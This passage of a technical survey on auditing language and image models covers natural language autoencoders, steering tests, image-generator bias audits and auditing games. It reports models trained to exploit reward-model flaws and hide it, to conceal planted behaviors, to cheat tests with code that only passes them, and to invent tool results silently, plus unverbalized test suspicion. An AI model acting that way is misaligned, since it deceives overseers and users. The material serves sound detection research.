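Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always returned this average would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be from always returning the average.

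Training has two stages:

1. In the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads the text up to a given token and summarizes what a language model would probably be using to predict the next one. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the hidden states, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.
2. In the main stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the hidden state more accurately. The reconstructor trains on the new descriptions at the same time. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

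The objective does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers wrote garbled text even as the FVE increased. Penalizing large departures from the warm-start style helps keep the descriptions in plain English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

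The verbalizer needs no question, which helps when the auditor doesn't know what to ask and avoids hinting at the expected answer. When the same researchers trained activation oracles, rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10 points.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every hidden state becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

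### Changing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An NLA description of the hidden state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

They tested this by steering. In the description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and they added the difference between these, $\Delta$, to the hidden state at the end of the line:

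$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With a steering strength $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole hidden state with the reconstruction of the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same method changed the rhyme consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

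The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply make "mouse" more likely in any text. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the system prompt and steered the model with the resulting difference vector. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. The original behavior of giving even numbers is fragile, however, and did not recur through Anthropic's public interface.

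*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* interprets the experiment more cautiously. The added vector contains the meaning of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers lead to a penalty. The experiment would then show that this part of the hidden state affects which number the model chooses, but would not establish the researchers' suggestion that it is a belief about rewards.

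### Tracing unexpected replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka, but that word did not seem to trigger the Russian reply. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

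They then examined five conversations, in each of which the model had switched to a different language. In every case, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to have inferred from weak cues that the user's native language was not English.

This suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the reply in the original language, the model would learn to guess the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. Retraining without them would be a stronger test of whether they caused the problem.

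The NLA suggested where to look, but the search itself did not depend on the NLA, so it could have shown the hypothesis to be wrong. An auditor without access to the training data could still have done the champagne test, but could not have traced the cause.

### False details and reliable themes

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training.

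Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones. For a text about Korean historical records, one description correctly identified the subject but also named a historical source that the text did not mention. Most false claims were similarly related to the text.

When the researchers described the hidden states at the last ten tokens of each text, they also found that claims recurring at several positions were more likely to be true. They therefore look for recurring themes and give little weight to a detail that appears only once.

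These results cover only claims about the text, which a reader can check. Readers have no similar way to check a claim that the model is trying to mislead someone. Such claims could be less reliable, but no one has measured by how much.

Training can reduce the false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward from a judge model for true claims and a penalty for false ones. They did this only for the last 50 rounds of training, after 500 ordinary ones, and the claims became substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, a description of a list of music genres changed from "DIY indie music blog in Washington DC" to a general remark about a music listing.

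### Whether reconstruction tests the explanation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the reconstruction error automatically tests whether each description identifies the hidden state, but not whether it explains what the hidden state does.

Suppose a description contains two claims, that the hidden state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the vector. Suppose the second is then replaced with a false claim, that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score depends on the wording only through the reconstructed vector, so if the true and false descriptions produced similar vectors, they would score about equally well.

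Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the reconstructor favors true claims, since deleting them increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones. But deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. The critics say they would expect this if the score measures closeness to the hidden state, because true claims are usually the closest. The pattern was also too noisy to verify individual claims, and all the claims were about the text.

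*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested a published NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time in its descriptions to a false alternative. Reconstructions from the original descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim made a noticeable difference to the score for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive. In a related control where the hidden state definitely contained a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time.

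The score held up under paraphrasing but dropped sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject. This is partly because the hidden state itself contains few specifics. Probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. The verbalizer may therefore be adding details that the hidden state doesn't contain.

An NLA can also score well while using a private code. In experiments with artificial texts, where Dingeto knew the true content of every hidden state, all five standard training runs produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. An independently trained reconstructor relied on the false wording much less but still relied on the true claims. An auditor could use a second reconstructor like this to check an NLA for a private code.

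*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to compare complete accounts of a hidden state. The correct account beat accounts of other hidden states in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a fluent account with a single false claim only 60.2% of the time. There were only 35 comparisons of the second kind, and the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so this result is compatible with guessing. The study tested one published natural language autoencoder and included only claims that could be checked against the conversation itself.

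More training can also improve reconstruction while making the descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer math problems without writing out its reasoning, and checked whether the descriptions named a plausible solution method. The descriptions did so more often early in training but less often later, even though reconstruction kept improving.

### Using steering to check a description

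*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* does not reject the method. It proposes that an auditor check claims about what a hidden state does with the same technique that changed the rhyme. Suppose that a description of the hiring model's hidden state says the applicant's gender is influencing its recommendation. The auditor could test this as follows:

1. Sample several descriptions of the hidden state, and choose a claim that recurs.
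2. Change only that claim, for example from a female applicant to a male one, and run both versions through the reconstructor.
3. Compare the two vectors. If they are almost the same, the reconstruction score does not support the claim, and there is nothing to steer with.
4. Otherwise, add the difference to the hidden state and measure the rejection rate. Repeat this with random vectors of the same length and with an edit to an irrelevant claim.

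If the rejection rate changes only for the edit about gender, this direction affects the recommendation. But the model may not have used it in the original run, because steering can activate a dormant pathway. The auditor should also swap the names in the prompt and check whether the rejection rate moves the same way. If the edit about gender has no effect, that is only weak evidence against the claim, since even the rhyme edit changed the rhyme only about half the time.

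A claim that the model suspected a test but didn't say so is much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of such suspicion in descriptions of 50 hidden states per transcript. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs in more than 5% of the transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The share of transcripts with signs fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model toward thinking about tests.

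These checks show that something in the hidden states tracks how test-like a prompt is. As the critics point out, a hidden state that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way, so it remains unclear whether the model believes that someone is testing it.

### Whether the output says more than the input

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so it could infer the input text from the hidden state, then describe that text or answer questions about it as any other reader would. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LatentQA decoders, the forerunners of activation oracles, and on Patchscopes, which inserts hidden states into a model without training it to read them.

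On a standard test with questions such as which currency a country uses, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time, the same as Llama itself when given the input text and the question. Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. The test therefore can't show that either method extracts anything beyond what the text provides.

The researchers then trained the model under study on facts about invented people, with invented countries and foods. The decoders received only hidden states from prompts about these people, and neither method answered any question correctly. In another experiment, the researchers trained the decoder on the facts instead. It then gave the invented answers in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. The model under study had never learned these facts, so the answers came from the decoder's own knowledge.

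The secret-word tests suggest that newer methods can do better. The prompts don't contain the word, and the activation oracles were never trained on the models that had learned it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used NLAs to describe the difference between a secret-keeping model's hidden states and those of the original model, which revealed the word for most of the models. The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues also recovered some facts about invented people that only the fine-tuned model had learned, but accuracy was 14% for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The invented people's favorite foods and sports were real ones, so an oracle could name the right answer without having learned a new word.

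Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on most of their accuracy tests. Their strongest evidence comes from a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models (the programs that score answers during training) and to hide that it did so. One of its habits was adding chocolate to recipes. Without seeing the training data, an automated auditor with an NLA could discover why the model did this, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

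The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the suspect model, so its output may reflect what its weights retained from training rather than what the hidden states contain. But an NLA for a later layer described some of the habits without mentioning reward models, which suggests that the choice of hidden state affects the output. The source of the information matters for a claim about what the model represented at a particular moment, but it may not matter for an audit of the whole model, because the copied weights are also evidence about that model.

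Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few hidden states than when it read the document. The hidden states evidently contained information that the model did not use when it answered from the document.

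Claude Opus 4.8, however, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when it read only the documents, so the text already contained the information and a stronger model could find it. An auditor should therefore compare any of these methods with the best available model reading the same text, especially since NLAs and similar tools did not help predict the effects of prompt edits in the CHIVE experiments.

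Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of the hidden states at the invented result suggested it was fake, with phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts did so. This is promising for detecting confabulated résumé summaries, but the results varied greatly between training runs of the NLA. Someone reading the whole transcript might also have noticed the tool had failed.

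## Explaining image generators

Suppose the company with the hiring model also generates pictures for its job advertisements, and nearly every surgeon in them is a man. As with text, an auditor can investigate this by editing prompts, measuring how often the surgeons are men, and studying the vectors inside the model. Scoring the outputs is harder than with text because a person or another model has to decide what each picture shows.

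### From noise to a picture

Most of the text-to-image models that researchers can study from the inside are latent diffusion models. As Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *What the DAAM*, they generate a picture in four steps:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into one embedding per token.
2. The software fills a grid, which represents the picture in compressed form, with random numbers.
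3. A denoising network estimates which part of the grid is noise, using the embeddings as a guide, and the software removes some of that noise. It repeats this step, for example 30 times.
4. A decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

The prompt guides the denoising through cross-attention layers. These compute a weight for every pair of grid position and token:

$$M = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

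The network computes $Q$ from the grid and $K$ from the token embeddings, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors it compares. The weights at each grid position add up to one and determine how much each token contributes there.

Many models use a technique called classifier-free guidance (*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026)). At each step, they run the network with and without the prompt, then exaggerate the difference between the two estimates to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. An auditor should keep the strength of this guidance constant.

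Newer diffusion models such as FLUX use a transformer as the denoising network, and Qwen-Image includes a language model. Other systems generate pictures within a multimodal language model, which handles text and images in one network. They can represent a picture as tokens from a visual vocabulary and sample the tokens one at a time, like words. Such a system may have no starting noise to hold fixed, in which case the auditor can only compare rates.

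### Changing one word

With an open-weight diffusion model, an auditor can set the seed, the number from which the software generates its random numbers. A counterfactual test then works as follows:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one word, such as "a portrait of a surgeon" and "a corporate portrait of a surgeon".
2. Choose 100 seeds and generate a picture from each prompt with each seed, keeping all other settings the same.
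3. Shuffle the pictures and label each one without looking at its prompt. Allow "can't tell" as an answer.
4. Compare the two rates, and count how many pairs changed in each direction.
5. Repeat the test with a control edit, such as "a detailed portrait of a surgeon".

Suppose 15 pairs change from a man to a woman and 3 change the other way. If the edit had no effect, both directions would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.008. This calculation is McNemar's test.

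Using the same seed gives both pictures the same starting noise, but the rest of the picture can still change. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) shows that replacing "lemon cake" with other cakes while keeping the seed produced completely different compositions. A surgeon's gender might therefore change because the whole scene changed, so the test needs many seeds and a control edit. The results also apply only to the model tested, because seeds aren't comparable across models.

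### When a service rewrites the prompt

In many commercial services, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it, and users typically can't turn this off. If an auditor changes one word, the rewriter may change many others, so the test no longer isolates the effect of that word on the image model.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) tested DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 with 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and with versions that named a place and were written in a language spoken there. The systems' prompt rewriters added "snow" and "pine" to prompts about Finland, even when the subject was advertising or politics, and added pyramids and sphinxes to prompts about Egypt.

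To test whether these additions affected the pictures, the researchers gave two open models that have no rewriter both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions for Australia, India, the UK and the US. Kangaroos became distinctive of the Australian pictures, and pubs of the British ones, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts.

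In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) found that DALL-E favored women in their test. They suggest that OpenAI's rewriting of prompts may have caused this.

Some services return the rewritten prompt through their programming interface but not on their website, and the auditor should save it with each picture. If two rewritten prompts differ in more than the edited word, comparing their pictures tests the whole service rather than the image model alone. This may be the more relevant comparison for the company with the job advertisements.

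### Two audits with edited prompts

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) generated portraits of hospital staff with six open-weight models, varying one word in the prompt. They made 100 pictures per prompt and labeled all 15,000 by hand. FLUX.1-dev drew a man in 5% of "beautiful" portraits of surgeons and 67% of "corporate" ones, although neither word mentions gender. Qwen-Image drew only male surgeons whichever word they used, and all six models drew only female nurses. When a rate is at 0% or 100%, a word may still influence the model without changing the gender shown in any picture.

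An audit that uses only one wording could therefore be badly misleading. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) recommends at least three to five wordings. Small samples also make results less precise. Some of the paper's rates for GPT-image-1, for example, came from 20 pictures each and had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explicit request can override a model's default. They wrote sets of three prompts, such as "A person sprinting on a track field" and the same sentence with "Black person" or "White person". Each set is based on a stereotype from earlier tests of language models. They used Qwen-Image to generate images from each prompt with three seeds. A vision-language model, which can read both images and text, judged whether each picture showed the first attribute, the second, or neither.

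Dai and colleagues kept only the 1,831 sets, out of 4,705, in which Qwen-Image leaned toward the stereotype, so their results don't describe prompts in general. In the selected sets, when the prompt left the attribute open, 52% of the pictures showed the stereotype and 5% showed the opposite. When they generated pictures again for 300 of these sets with new seeds, 61% of the sets still leaned toward the stereotype, compared with 9% of 300 rejected sets.

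The explicit requests are more informative:

| Neutral pictures that showed the stereotype | Requests for the stereotype that succeeded | Requests for the opposite that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | About 38% | About 38% |
| One or two | 81% | About 53% |
| All three | 97% | 54% |

In the last group, 31% of the pictures that should have contradicted the stereotype showed it instead. For example, "a woman mover helping with relocation" produced a man in every picture the researchers sampled. The gap in this group was about as large with new seeds. Stable Diffusion 3, which the researchers had not used to choose the prompts, showed the same pattern.

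The judge could have created some of this pattern. If it tended to rate unclear pictures of certain scenes as stereotypical, those scenes would seem to have a strong default and to keep it even when the prompt asked for the opposite. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared with a second judge, GPT-5.4. Twelve people also rated the pictures from 100 sets on a scale from 0 to 5, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the first judge's ratings on the same scale.

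Some attributes can't be studied this way. For sexual orientation, nationality, disability and socioeconomic status, the judges answered "neither" for more than 70% of the neutral pictures, so a low rate of stereotypes for these attributes doesn't show that the model avoids them.

### Grouping pictures by their embeddings

An auditor who labels images must choose the categories in advance. In *Stable Bias* (2023), an influential early audit, Luccioni and colleagues instead clustered the embeddings of portraits generated from prompts that named different genders and ethnicities, then checked which clusters the pictures of various professions fell into. This avoids assigning a gender or ethnicity to an invented person, but clothing or background can also influence the clusters.

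*When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for stereotypes in pictures of objects. It compared prompts such as "car" and "car for women", using five image generators, eight kinds of object and 20 pictures per prompt. A vision-language model labeled features such as color and shape. A researcher checked 1,040 of the labels and agreed with 92% of them.

In 852 cases, all 20 pictures shared the same value for a feature. For example, all of Flux's laptops for women were rose gold. Choi and colleagues report this as 26.6% of combinations of model, object and demographic group, but that percentage matches a total of 3,200, which also counts each feature separately and includes the neutral prompts. Uniform pictures are not necessarily stereotyped, since GPT Image-1 also drew 20 sedans out of 20 for the neutral prompt. A change from the neutral prompt is better evidence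 of stereotyping. GPT Image-1's toasters were all silver for the neutral prompt, but 90% were light pink when the prompt said "for women".

The researchers also mapped the pictures' CLIP embeddings in two dimensions with UMAP. Cars for men and cars for women formed separate clusters for three of the models. When they prompted GPT Image-1 to avoid stereotypical styles, the two clusters merged into one small cluster. Cluster sizes on such maps are unreliable, but the feature labels also show that the groups became more alike and that the pictures within each group became more uniform. An auditor who checked only the difference between groups would have missed this loss of variety.

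Software can also propose the categories. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) automatically found criteria for grouping pictures of different occupations. The direction of bias it identified matched human judgments 72% of the time, so the auditor still has to look at the pictures in each group.

### Bias in the scoring model

CLIP, the most common scoring model, has one encoder for images and one for text. Training on captioned pictures gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a portrait, an auditor compares its embedding with those of "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" and chooses the caption with the higher cosine similarity.

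*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such classifiers on 6,000 generated pictures that two people had labeled. All seven recognized men more reliably than women. The last column below, calculated from their accuracy, shows the results five of them would give for a generator that draws equal numbers of men and women.

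| Classifier | Men labeled correctly | Women labeled correctly | Reported share of men (true share 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97% | 90% | 54% |
| FairFace | 99% | 88% | 55% |
| MiVOLO | 99% | 81% | 59% |
| Face++ | 98% | 77% | 61% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 96% | 37% | 80% |

An auditor who relied on CLIP-Uncertain would wrongly conclude that a balanced generator draws four men for every woman. This ratio assumes that the classifier discards equal numbers of men and women as unclear. The problem is not apparent from CLIP-Uncertain's overall accuracy of 78%, because most of the test pictures showed men.

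Unclear pictures cause further errors. In about 12% of cases, the people couldn't determine a gender, for example because the picture showed several people or no face. Plain CLIP labels these pictures anyway. A variant called CLIP-Prob discards uncertain cases, but it also discarded 81% of the clear pictures, leaving about 4 of 20 for a typical prompt. Lyu and colleagues measure bias by dividing the difference between the numbers of men and women by their total, then averaging over prompts. With four pictures per prompt, a balanced generator would score 0.38 on average by chance, compared with 0.18 for 20 pictures. The smaller sample probably contributed to CLIP-Prob's 27% overestimate of one model's bias.

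People can detect these errors by labeling a random subsample of pictures from each prompt without seeing the classifier's answers. The auditor should then calculate the error rates for men and women separately. If the subsample contains only a few women, it needs to be larger. The auditor can use the error rates to correct the measured shares, as with text.

A second classifier can't replace the human labels. *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) compared CLIP with DeepFace, another classifier, on 140 people in pictures of doctors. The two classifiers agreed on 84%, and the paper concluded that CLIP was largely unbiased. But DeepFace classified 13 people as women, while the published figures imply that CLIP classified about 33 as women. Without human labels, we can't tell which count is closer to the truth.

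Researchers also use CLIP similarity, under the name CLIPScore, to measure how well a picture matches a text. *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023) found gender bias in this score for more than half of the terms it tested. An auditor who uses CLIPScore to rate how well pictures depict "a surgeon" could give pictures of women lower scores than equally good pictures of men.

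### Which words affect which parts of a picture

With access to the weights, an auditor can also examine the cross-attention layers. Tang and colleagues' method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), produces a heat map for each word. It enlarges the attention weights to the size of the picture and adds them up over all denoising steps $t$, layers $\ell$ and attention heads $h$:

$$D_k[x, y] = \sum_{t,\ell,h} \tilde{M}_{t,\ell,h}[x, y, k]$$

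Here $k$ is the word, $x$ and $y$ are the coordinates in the picture, and $\tilde{M}$ is the enlarged map of weights.

Tang and colleagues compared the maps for nouns with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. At the best threshold, the overlap was 58 to 65%, versus about 20% for marking the whole picture. People also rated most maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives as good. These tests show the maps are plausible, but a faithful map must also predict what happens when someone changes the attention.

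Hertz and colleagues ran such a test on another model, Imagen. They saved the attention maps from the lemon cake picture and inserted them while the model drew a different cake. The composition now stayed the same, so the maps control the layout. They can also override the prompt. When the researchers replaced "bicycle" with "car" but kept the old maps throughout, the model still drew a bicycle.

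Tang and colleagues used the same technique to test their own interpretation of an attention map. For the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covered much of the shed as well as the shovel. When they kept the attention maps fixed and changed "rusty" to "wooden", the shed turned wooden too. The adjective did affect the background, as they had inferred from the map, though they tested only a few prompts.

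An attention map shows where a word has an effect, but not what the effect is. A map that highlights the face for "surgeon" doesn't show why the face is a man's. The text encoder also mixes information between tokens, so the embedding at "surgeon" may carry some of the meaning of "corporate". Adding up all attention heads can blur the map further, so *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) selects the heads that respond most to the concept under study.

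### Concept directions

An auditor can study what the model associates with "surgeon" by comparing the vectors for neutral, feminine and masculine prompts. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) did this for three versions of Stable Diffusion. Neutral prompts were closer to masculine ones than to feminine ones, both in the text embeddings and in the denoising network. The paper concludes that gender bias originates in the text embeddings, but this closeness is only correlational evidence.

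An intervention can test whether such a direction affects the generated images. *SCALEX* (2025) checks the meaning of its vectors by using them to guide image generation. Dai and colleagues tried to reduce stereotypes by steering the prompt embeddings or rewriting the prompt. The best settings improved a combined score for bias and fit to the prompt by up to 9.5 points when the researchers supplied the stereotype each prompt evoked, but by at most 2.9 points when the method had to look it up.

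As with text, successful steering doesn't show that the direction caused the original default. To test whether it did, the auditor could move the text embedding of "a portrait of a surgeon" to the midpoint between its masculine and feminine versions. If the model still drew mostly men, the denoising network would probably be contributing to the bias.

### Features inside the denoising network

Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that the auditor didn't specify. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained them on SDXL Turbo, a fast diffusion model, using 1.5 million prompts. They chose the four parts of the network that affected the picture most and learned 5,120 features for each. Because the network holds a vector for each position in the grid, a feature also has a location in the picture. Researchers can therefore add it in one place only:

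$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\, f$$

Here $\Delta D_{ij}$ is what that part of the network adds at position $(i, j)$, $f$ is the feature's vector, and $A_{ij}$ sets how strongly to add it there.

To test the features, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise but different prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" instead of "pig". They took the features most characteristic of the pig, inserted them where the bunny was, and removed some of the bunny's features. The resulting picture combined traits of both animals.

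An evaluation on 296 pairs of prompts used CLIP to measure how far each edited picture moved toward the other prompt, and also measured how much the picture changed overall. For the same amount of change, editing autoencoder features moved the picture further toward the other prompt than editing individual neurons or simple steering did in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere in the picture. Simple steering was also highly effective, so an auditor who only wants to change the output may not need an autoencoder.

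The interventions also suggest that different parts of the network have different roles. One part mattered most for edits to color, material, background and style, and another for edits to objects and content. The features also work without further training in the full SDXL model, which uses many more denoising steps.

These edits concern what a prompt asks for, but the model fills in the surgeon's gender by default. To study that default, the auditor could find features that are more active for "a male surgeon" than for "a female surgeon" and subtract them while the model draws "a surgeon" with new seeds. As a control, the auditor could subtract random features of the same strength. People should label the images, because a distorted face could change CLIP's classification even if the person still looked like a man.

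## Checking explanations against known answers and predictions

Nobody has a verified explanation of why the image model draws mostly male surgeons or why the hiring model rejected Anna, so explanation methods have to be tested on cases where an auditor can check the results. Researchers can train a model to hide a behavior and see whether auditors find it. They can have an observer use an explanation to predict the result of an experiment. They can also delete the words that an explanation marks as important and measure how the output changes.

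### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior and another tries to find out what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models. Three of the four teams discovered this, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* by Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026). But four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the game.

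Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of the human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They trained each model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 behaviors, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behavior from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods.

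The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model, uses one additional tool and then lists ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. A run succeeds if another language model judges that at least one guess matches that behavior. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
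| Write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continue an answer whose first words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Steer the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only control of the model's input and access to its output. They worked this well only when an auxiliary model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

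Tools that read or change hidden states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by about 4 percentage points.

Useful evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoder features and 1 of 16 without them. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The features related to programming competitions, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behavior. The success rate therefore depends on both the tool and the agent using it, and a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might succeed more often with the same features.

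The score also does not penalize false alarms, so a list with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. A company that received this list would have to investigate all ten guesses. An auditor can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the same agent on a model with no planted behavior.

### Planted behaviors can be too easy to find

Training on a narrow topic can leave traces that are visible even when the model processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary texts through models before and after such training. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the hidden states:

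$$\bar{\delta}_j = \operatorname{mean}_x\left[h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\right]$$

Researchers compared a model's hidden states before and after training on false facts about baking cakes. When they applied a method that translates vectors into tokens to the difference, "Culinary" got the highest probability. When they added the difference to the trained model's hidden states and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cake baking.

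An agent based on GPT-5 received this information and could also send five prompts to the models. It identified at least the broad purpose of the training for 30 of 33 models (91%). An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no information about hidden states did so for 39%. However, broad training, such as the training that turns a model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. The 91% is therefore weak evidence that the method would find a behavior that emerged in ordinary training.

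Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. Mixing in ordinary text removed most of the trace, but in some models it also weakened the planted beliefs, so a tool might do worse on those models because there is less to find.

Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this when they gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often with each.

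On average, activation oracles still led to the right answer about the quirk 41.1% of the time for models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time for models that had learned it by imitating the answers of one of those models. This may be because the imitating models were not trained on the unusual text, only on another model's normal-sounding answers.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. The oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The best results usually required a copy of the model from before the training, which an auditor of a commercial model may not have.

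These models had only about a billion weights, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones. The variation is still a good reason to test a tool on several versions of the same planted behavior. For the hiring model, an auditor could plant a bias against one group of names in three ways: with a short additional training run, by mixing biased examples into a much broader training run, and by training an unbiased model to imitate a biased one. If the tool finds the bias only in the first version, it may be detecting the training method rather than the bias.

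### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen and colleagues used the CHIVE experiments, which don't require planted behaviors, to test whether activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders help an observer predict the effect of a prompt edit.

Each test item is a claim that a certain edit substantially changes how often a behavior occurs. A claim is labeled true if the measured change was 50 points or more, and false if it was 15 or less. For Gemma-3-27B, 682 claims were true and 612 were false. The false claims were not obviously wrong, because an investigator model had selected each edit as promising enough to test.

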